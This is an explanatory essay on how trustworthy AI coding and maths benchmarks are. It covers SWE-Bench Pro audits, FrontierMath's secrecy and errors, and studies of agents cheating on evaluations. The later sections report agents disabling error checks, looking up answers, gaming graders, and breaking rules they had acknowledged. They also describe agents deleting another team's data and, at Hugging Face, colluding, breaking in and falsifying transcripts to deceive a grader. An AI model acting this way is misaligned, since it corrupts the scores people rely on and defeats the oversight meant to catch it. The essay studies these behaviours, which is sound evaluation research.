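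OpenAI published its audit on July 8 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who checked their reports judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286, and their judgements put the number at 249 (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% therefore describes the whole public set, unlike February's 59.4%. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

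Some of the faults were familiar from February, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description specified one space, but whose hidden test required two. Other descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

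The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which looks odd if a third of the tasks were broken. A model scoring 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but only 482 were sound by the engineers' count, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

Lenient tests explain part of this. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 tasks the model passed despite a fault of another kind, perhaps by guessing, remembering or looking up what the tests required. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of its successes on the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix rather than working it out.

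### Did OpenAI drop the test because it was losing?

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5 on the same day as the audit. Three days later, the Chinese web portal Sina carried a repost whose headline began "Double standards?!" (*双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准*, 2026). It quoted unnamed users who said OpenAI had turned against SWE-Bench Pro as soon as Grok 4.5 beat GPT-5.5 on it. They complained that OpenAI treated the test as authoritative when its own model won and as broken when it lost.

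The chart in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) shows GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, behind Anthropic's Fable (80.4%) and Opus 4.8 (69.2%), Grok 4.5 (64.7%) and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 (62.1%). OpenAI had been behind since at least April, when it launched GPT-5.5.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's score on SWE-Bench Pro | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | OpenAI recommends the test | 56.8% (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 53.4% (Opus 4.6) |
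| April | OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 | about 59% | 64.3% (Opus 4.7) |
| July 8 | OpenAI withdraws its recommendation | about 59% | about 80% (Fable 5) |
| July 9 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | about 80% (Fable 5) |

The February scores come from an informal source, Backlist's *Claude Opus 4.8 scores 58% on DeepSWE Bench, Pass@1*, so OpenAI's early lead is less certain than the other claims in this section.

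The Grok 4.5 launch can't have prompted the audit, which involved 1,430 reviews (five for each of 286 tasks). OpenAI could hardly have organised that in a day. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI had already expressed doubts in April, when it added a note to GPT-5.5's score saying that laboratories had seen signs of memorisation.

A more serious suspicion is that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro because its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on it. OpenAI must have known that Sol would trail Fable 5 by about 15 points, and it withdrew its support the day before the launch. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* also connects the two events. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), drew attention to coding tests on which Sol came first, such as DeepSWE, where it beat Fable 5 by 72.7% to 69.7%. The timing was convenient for OpenAI, but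 the company did include Sol's poor SWE-Bench Pro score in its results table, along with Anthropic's much better ones.

The audit's main finding doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because others had already reported the same kinds of fault. The LessWrong post appeared when OpenAI apparently still led the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. When it substituted DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 65 points to 76, which put it ahead of Opus 4.8 and behind only Fable 5, with 77.

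These checks also have weaknesses. The LessWrong author and Datacurve relied heavily on a language model's judgement, and Datacurve gains when people adopt DeepSWE. Jain works for Cursor, which makes coding tools. Cursor helped train Grok 4.5 and has been bought by SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so Jain's employer competes with the maker of the model he criticised. These weaknesses don't disprove the faults, and anyone can confirm the error about the number 3 by reading the test.

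The evidence is much weaker on whether the faults changed the ranking. If they hurt all models about equally, Fable 5 would still lead. With task-by-task labels, anyone could check this by removing the broken tasks and recalculating the scores, but OpenAI published no such labels for either audit. Ganhotra, who wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, criticises OpenAI for not publishing them.

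### Competitors as auditors

OpenAI was unusually well placed to find the faults. It had 64 attempts by o3 at every task, and it could read GPT-5.2's reasoning, which revealed the model's memory of Django's release notes. It could also pay engineers for at least 828 reviews in February and 1,430 in July. Few outsiders have such access or money. The main published criticism of SWE-Bench Pro before July came from people who used AI judges on samples of 30 or 100 tasks.

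But a company also has more reason to audit a test on which its models do badly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has looked for similar faults in tests on which its models do well, or what it found. Such selective disclosure can mislead even if every published audit is accurate.

The choice of tasks to audit can also favor one model. Suppose two models each pass 400 of 500 tasks. One developer reviews the 100 tasks its own model failed and removes 20 that have faulty tests. The rival model had passed ten of those 20. The developer's model now scores 400 out of 480, or 83.3%, and the rival scores 390, or 81.3%. The developer has gained a two-point lead even though every correction was justified. OpenAI chose the February tasks based on its own model's failures, but it gained no lead in this way because it dropped the benchmark instead of publishing a corrected score.

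An auditor could avoid the problem by choosing tasks at random, or by reviewing all those that any leading model failed. Announcing an audit before the developer knows how its next model will score would also help. Independent evaluators have less at stake in the ranking. Epoch AI still publishes SWE-bench Verified results but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### What developers report now

In July, OpenAI recommended no replacement and asked others to build new tests with experienced programmers. Developers have since relied more on DeepSWE, which all four companies in Marie's comparison reported scores on in September, and on Terminal-Bench, in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands.

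These scores also depend on the set-up. SpaceXAI reported 62.0% for Grok 4.5 on the first version of DeepSWE, where each model ran in its developer's own harness. On version 1.1, which Datacurve ran in a single harness, Grok 4.5 scored 53%, while Fable, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each scored about three or four points higher than before. Both the version and the harness changed, so it isn't clear which caused Grok 4.5's nine-point drop.

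Benchmark makers have also started to repair tests instead of replacing them. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which keeps the 66 tasks of version 4.0 but corrects graders that had rejected valid solutions.

Several companies have written their own benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on a test called Expert-SWE, but none for other companies' models. Cursor cites OpenAI's February audit among its reasons for building CursorBench. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called FrontierCode, for which maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old and new versions. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place with 50.0% to last place with 23.9%, so the company is unlikely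 to have designed the new version to favor its own model.

Private tasks are harder to memorise than bugs from public projects, but they are also harder to audit. No outsider could audit Expert-SWE the way the LessWrong author audited SWE-Bench Pro.

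## Do secret test questions prevent gaming?

Secrecy works well against one kind of gaming, training on the test questions, because a model can't memorise questions that its developer never had. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, according to *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues). The model had probably memorised the older solutions.

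In practice, it is hard to keep the questions from the developer. An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send every question to the company's servers, where the company could record them. A developer can also work out answers from scores, by changing one answer, resubmitting the set and seeing whether the score rises. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer can train on similar ones. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key or learn who else has seen it. Nearly all of these problems have come up with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with secret questions.

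### Who could see FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The problems came in three tiers, from very hard undergraduate exercises to questions a doctoral student might explore early on. Software checks each answer, which is often a whole number or a formula, so a model doesn't have to write a proof. The leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, thought the hardest tier might hold AI up for several years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

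The contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email each other about the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

The following month, an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the connection. The contractor wrote that most people had expected the questions to stay fully private and only Epoch to run the test.

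Epoch set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems, and it could see them and their solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch conceded that it could and should have told every contributor that an AI company was paying for the work.

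Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A contributor doubted a written promise would help much, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept it, and developers often train on test data without noticing.

Other readers pointed out that the promise didn't stop OpenAI from testing many small experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Baidu gained the same kind of advantage from its 200 submissions to ImageNet. OpenAI's rivals could not do this with FrontierMath, because they had no copy of it.

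The held-out set was also a weaker safeguard than it first appeared. Besiroglu described it as already allowing independent checks, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed that o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet. The finished set would contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would have the questions but not the solutions.

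Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had not yet said whether it had used its access to FrontierMath data. OpenAI has denied using any of the data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and no one has published evidence that it did.

Branford and Kraft argue that a deal like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", though they grant that intentional misconduct is hard to prove. They are right that outsiders had no way to check a verbal promise. But the deal gave OpenAI no obvious way to distort the scores Epoch measured for other companies' models, and Epoch could still test OpenAI's own models on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

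### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that on April 18, 2025, Epoch published results from its own test of OpenAI's newly released o3 model. The model scored about 10%.

OpenAI had hinted at one reason in December. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a lot of computing on each problem. The results OpenAI published that month also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer said OpenAI had given the model far longer to reason than its users would get.

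Epoch lists two more possible reasons for the gap in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI may have used a better harness, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on the earlier set is 45 problems. If Epoch's set contained all 180 and the released model had solved only those same 45, it would still have scored over 15%.

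A harness can easily make this much difference. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private tasks with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Testing with the second harness also cost less, at $19,000 rather than $26,000.

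Both o3 scores may therefore be accurate, and the low one is some evidence that o3 had not memorised the solutions. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Epoch's test, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far more than 10%, even without extra computing. This doesn't entirely rule out memorisation by the December version, which was a different model. The fairer complaint is that Chen compared o3's result with scores of less than 2% for "all offerings out there", although o3 wasn't yet available and customers would not get the settings behind its 25%.

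### What the held-out problems revealed

In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent some weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. OpenAI funded this tier too, but Epoch withheld 20 of the problems from OpenAI entirely.

If a model had trained on the problems OpenAI could see, it should do worse on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro.

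| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The differences in the two rows are in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. Contamination would produce a gap like the one in Tiers 1–3, but the standard error of that gap is about 7.5 points, so chance could easily produce a 10-point gap. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. If the two groups were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

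An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out 20. It can't have memorised those five solutions from OpenAI's copy.

The comparison can rule out gross cheating but is poor at detecting anything subtler. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so contamination that added five or ten points could easily go unnoticed. The 53 are also only partly secret, because OpenAI has the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. And if OpenAI used its copy of the benchmark only to choose among training methods, its models might improve on both groups of problems, leaving no gap.

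Keeping a problem secret also doesn't guarantee that solving it requires the work its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the reasoning. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Epoch's rules allow models to look up published mathematics.

### Errors in secret questions

Until 2026, Epoch AI thought FrontierMath had few mistakes. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed a rate of 10% in one analysis. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, 量子位 reports, and Epoch began an independent review. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked.

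In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Outsiders could have done little to find these errors, because Epoch had published only 12 of the problems. One of those 12 had a mistake in its wording, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. By comparison, a LessWrong reader with an AI assistant found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks in February. OpenAI's privileged access, which had caused the scandal, also meant it could notice the errors. Anthropic and Google had no such access, so they could not have checked whether their models were losing points because of a faulty problem.

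Nineteen of the 50 problems in the original Tier 4 had errors and needed correction or removal. A model that scored close to 100% on that version would have looked suspicious, since it would presumably have had to reproduce some wrong answers.

### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for scoring. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41, or 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

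Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

Inside access can't explain much of this score. Epoch had kept 20 of the private Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and the revision removed seven private problems. Even if all seven came from those 20, the 41 remaining problems would include 13 that had been withheld. Astra missed only one problem overall, so it must have solved at least 12 of the 13. This assumes that Epoch hasn't shared them with OpenAI since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 37 of the 41 (90.2%), although only OpenAI had inside access. Astra's lead of three problems is too small to need a special explanation.

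The result is much weaker evidence about 2024. Astra is a different model from o3, and a company that can solve the problems honestly now might still have taken a shortcut when it couldn't. The evidence in OpenAI's favour for 2024 is that o3 scored 10% on problems for which OpenAI had most of the solutions. Neither score shows whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose among training methods, or how much that would have helped.

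Epoch has since turned to problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of them. Like tests built from future events, this benchmark needs no secret answer key, at least until someone publishes solutions.

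### Do private benchmarks last longer?

FrontierMath is a single case, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared 60 text-only benchmarks. Most of the candidate benchmarks came from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that major developers published between 2022 and 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top scores, and whether its test questions were public.

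They measured saturation with an index based on the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅. For a benchmark with *n* questions, they calculated

SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)]/√*n*), *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

*S* is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to separate, and near 0 when they are far apart. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 87%. SE is then about 10 points, *R* is 0.3 and *S* is 0.92, which the paper classes as very high saturation.

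By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (*S* of at least 0.7). Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation.

That conclusion rests on a comparison of four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. If private benchmarks became saturated as often as the whole sample, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four were saturated, so even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. Comparing index values is more sensitive than counting saturated benchmarks, but four cases are still too few to rule out a substantial benefit. The study also measured each benchmark's saturation at only one point in time, so it is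 only indirect evidence of how quickly benchmarks become saturated.

Another weakness of the index is that its formula uses √*n* where the usual standard error would use *n*, so it treats 400 questions as if they were 20. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, *S* in the example drops from 0.92 to 0.17, which counts as low. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. We can trust the index to rank benchmarks by saturation, but the claim that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on the formula.

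Fast saturation doesn't show that the questions leaked. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself, because the top scores on a valid test also bunch together once models have mastered the task. If leakage were the main cause, private benchmarks should take longer to saturate than public ones. Their study found no sign of this, but with only four cases it could have missed a difference.

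Akhtar and colleagues favour a third explanation, that developers keep optimising for a fixed format until the scores converge. That would affect private benchmarks too, since a developer can practise on similar questions once it knows what kind to expect. They acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause.

The best evidence of whether gains on a particular benchmark are real comes from models whose developers had no access to the questions, and from new questions of the same kind and difficulty, as with GSM1k. The first kind of evidence suggests that progress on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was mostly real. Scores rose from about 5% to saturation in 14 months, and a company without access to the problems came within three of the top score. It is harder to tell how much of that progress extends to other forms of mathematics. Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems, but those problems are far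 harder, so the result doesn't settle the question.

### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's "content" secret and publishing its "design". The content consists of the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design explains what ability the benchmark is meant to measure and gives evidence that it measures that ability.

Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps its current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' college grades. NIST has taken a similar approach to face recognition, testing every vendor's software on the same hidden images and publishing detailed results.

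Truong and colleagues point out that it is harder to keep questions secret when testing AI than with the SAT. A student will forget most of the questions, while a company can store every one that an evaluator sends to its model. Epoch avoided this risk with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model on the servers of another company, Fireworks, but the connection failed so often that Epoch tested the model on only 100 problems from Tiers 1–3. This precaution works only for open-weight models. To test a closed model, an evaluator generally has to trust the developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model, not to keep the questions.

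People would also have to trust the organisation that runs the benchmark. Many such organisations take money from the companies they test, or sell them other services. Payment doesn't always lead to a good result, though. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and gave Epoch computing credits, and Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Technical failures affected eight of the 48 problems, so the score may have been somewhat higher without them. Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had not signed a non-disclosure agreement. In 2024 it could not disclose OpenAI's funding without permission, and that secrecy harmed its reputation more than the funding itself did.

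FrontierMath is already fairly close to the hybrid that Truong and colleagues recommend. Epoch publishes the prompt, the limits on computing, sample problems and a record of every correction. Contributors still couldn't learn from this who owned their work, and it didn't expose the errors in 42% of the problems. Truong and colleagues also want benchmark makers to disclose who defines a test and to allow outside audits, which would have helped more in this case.

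An auditor has to read the questions, however, so each audit adds people who might leak them. The owner of the questions also has to agree to the audit. Under the terms Epoch described in 2025, it would have needed OpenAI's written permission to show OpenAI's problems to an outside auditor.

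## What happens to a score when the model itself cheats?

A model can pass a benchmark without solving its problems, even when the questions are secret. CAISI, the US testing body, has a private version of CVE-Bench. In it, an agent (a model that can take actions such as running code) must exploit a particular software flaw to cause some effect on a server. NIST reports that several models caused the effect without using the flaw, and the scoring software gave them credit.

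### Why an agent learns to cheat

The software that grades an agent usually checks the result, not how the agent got it. A benchmark's makers may want to know whether a model can fix a bug, but their software only checks whether a set of tests passes. An agent with a computer and web access may look up the answer, which NIST calls solution contamination, or satisfy the grader without doing the task, which NIST calls grader gaming. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that was setting off an error check, it switched off the check instead.

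Developers can teach this behaviour by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in the rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose a model works honestly in 950 of 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 10% of them. In the other 50, it tries a shortcut that works 90% of the time. It then earns 95 rewards honestly and 45 through the shortcut. The shortcut makes up 5% of all attempts but nearly a third of the rewarded ones, so training will make it more common. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that complex forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run for an internal model, and that training reinforced them.

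Researchers can measure cheating most directly on tasks that no one can solve honestly. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks from 2025, includes tests that contradict each other, so a model can pass only by cheating. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* reports that GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate, at 76% of cases. Models presumably cheat less on tasks they can solve honestly.

A model can cheat without anyone at the company intending it, for example by finding a solution online during the test. This can raise a score just as much as deliberate cheating by a developer. In one deliberate case, the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench removed the agent OB-1 from its leaderboard because the developer, OpenBlock, had hidden encrypted solutions inside the program. OpenBlock apologised publicly.

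NIST also disregards the model's intent. It counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose as cheating, even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score is misleading either way. Models that attempt the task as intended also look worse by comparison.

A developer that publishes the uncorrected score benefits whether or not it knew about the cheating. Reiter argues that companies have little reason to look for cheating, since good scores raise their valuations and doubts from "obscure academics" don't lower them. He gives no figures, but a company that audits its own model for cheating can expect its score to fall or stay the same.

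### Why the audits disagree

In November 2025 CAISI published a review of logs from its earlier tests. It used a language model to search the logs for cheating, and people checked every case where cheating appeared to have succeeded. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, CAISI found four runs in which a model had looked up the solution online, three by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other nine models.

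Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. o4-mini passed five tasks (1.0%) with code that satisfied the tests but clearly would not have worked as a real fix. o3 passed two (0.4%) by looking up a later version of the software. Failed attempts at cheating were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench answers, and every guess was wrong.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating on the same benchmark. They work for the security company Dreadnode, and gave 22 models from seven developers the 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty. Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. (They later excluded 23 runs because one model had mostly ended its attempts without doing anything.)

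A language model read every transcript, the record of what an agent wrote and did, for signs of cheating. A simple program then searched the transcripts for suspicious actions. The language model reconsidered any case where the two disagreed, and a person decided any cases still in dispute. When the instructions did not mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved 26.1% of the tasks without any sign of it. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never cheated, and it passed no tasks.

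Part of the disagreement with CAISI is about what to count. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 37.1% of the 210 passes but 15.4% of the 506 runs. If failed attempts count too, models cheated in 167 runs, or 33.0%. Kouremetis and colleagues put CAISI's result at about 0.3% of all its Cybench logs. They also cite another audit that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs.

CAISI and Dreadnode also used different standards of proof. CAISI counted a Cybench run as cheating only if the model had found a solution and used it. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the model had searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even without confirmation that it had found a solution. Some of those models may have found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle themselves.

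Dreadnode's models also had more opportunity to cheat. Every agent had a web search tool, while CAISI's agents reached the web through general programming tools. Dreadnode's basic instructions did not forbid looking for solutions. CAISI's logs came from older models, none later than GPT-5, while Dreadnode tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. No one has run both audits on the same transcripts, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

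By NIST's definition, a model that uses a search tool the evaluator gave it has cheated, because the score no longer measures hacking ability. Some people would object that the model did nothing wrong. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a narrower definition that covers actions that are outside a task's scope or that its rules prohibit.

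AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with explicit limits, and all five tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI calls its figures a lower bound because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. The rates are much closer to the 18.6% that Dreadnode found once it told models not to look up solutions.

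ImpossibleBench found that more capable models generally cheated more. Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found such a clear trend, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. If that is right, cheating won't fade just because models get more capable, but developers can reduce it by changing how they train them.

### Telling models not to cheat

In its milder instruction, Dreadnode told the models to solve each puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. In the stricter one, it listed prohibited actions, warned that someone was monitoring the evaluation and threatened automatic failure.

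| Instruction | Runs with any cheating | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Milder | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Stricter | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The instructions took almost no effort to add, and web lookups fell from 161 runs to 25. But runs in which a model searched the test environment for answers rose from 15 to 20, and eight models still got at least one pass by cheating under the stricter instruction. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

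The last column also shows that many models could have solved the puzzles they cheated on. The figures for some of these models, out of 23 tasks, illustrate this.

| Model | All passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes, milder instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
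| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5.4's original score of ten seems to have overstated its ability only slightly, since it solved nine puzzles without cheating when told not to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues describe the score as inflated fivefold because only two of the ten passes were clean. Opus 4.8 also looks much weaker than GPT-5.5 when only clean passes are counted, with 8 to GPT-5.5's 15, but it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 with the milder instruction.

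Across all the models, the true inflation was therefore probably closer to 6 or 7 points than to the 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1%. Even 6 or 7 points is enough to change many rankings. Small differences between individual models mean little, because Dreadnode ran each combination once and estimates that chance alone can move a model's result by about four tasks.

Evaluators should tell a model not to cheat if they want to know what it can do, but they should perhaps leave that instruction out if they want to know how it will behave for ordinary users, since most users won't think to forbid cheating.

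### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which it keeps private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

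| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Rates for Google's models alone ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, which supports AISI's view that training matters. But these averages can hide cheating concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also get 0.8%.

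No one can subtract these percentages from a benchmark score, because Gray Swan's definition includes harmful shortcuts that would not help on most benchmarks. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Even so, a rate of 62.8% is a good reason to check the model's other results, such as the DeepSWE score that put it just behind GPT-6 Astra in September. An audit of the transcripts could show whether cheating contributed to that score.

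### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main apparent motive was to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

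OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many were stuck on tasks that had mistakenly been made impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93% were among those 198.

Most agents already had the right answers because they had found a general way to produce them. But they had also read the benchmark's published documentation, and in their written reasoning they expected a grader to check how they had obtained an answer. They hoped to use data held by Hugging Face to deceive it. OpenAI's own version of the grader made no such check, so the effort did not raise their scores.

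The two accounts differ slightly in emphasis. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents focused more on the scorer than on the answers. But OpenAI agrees that reasoning about the grader kept many agents working long after they had their answers. Such reasoning could in principle lead a model to underperform on purpose, but these agents were trying to score higher.

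The incident also weakens the case for relying on transcripts. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had false entries, all minor. If models lose rewards because of what their transcripts show, some may learn to hide their cheating instead of stopping. Dreadnode's stricter instruction also warned of monitoring. There is no evidence that its models falsified anything, but an auditor should still work from a record the agent can't alter.

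Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They state that they noted any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

### Which score should a developer publish?

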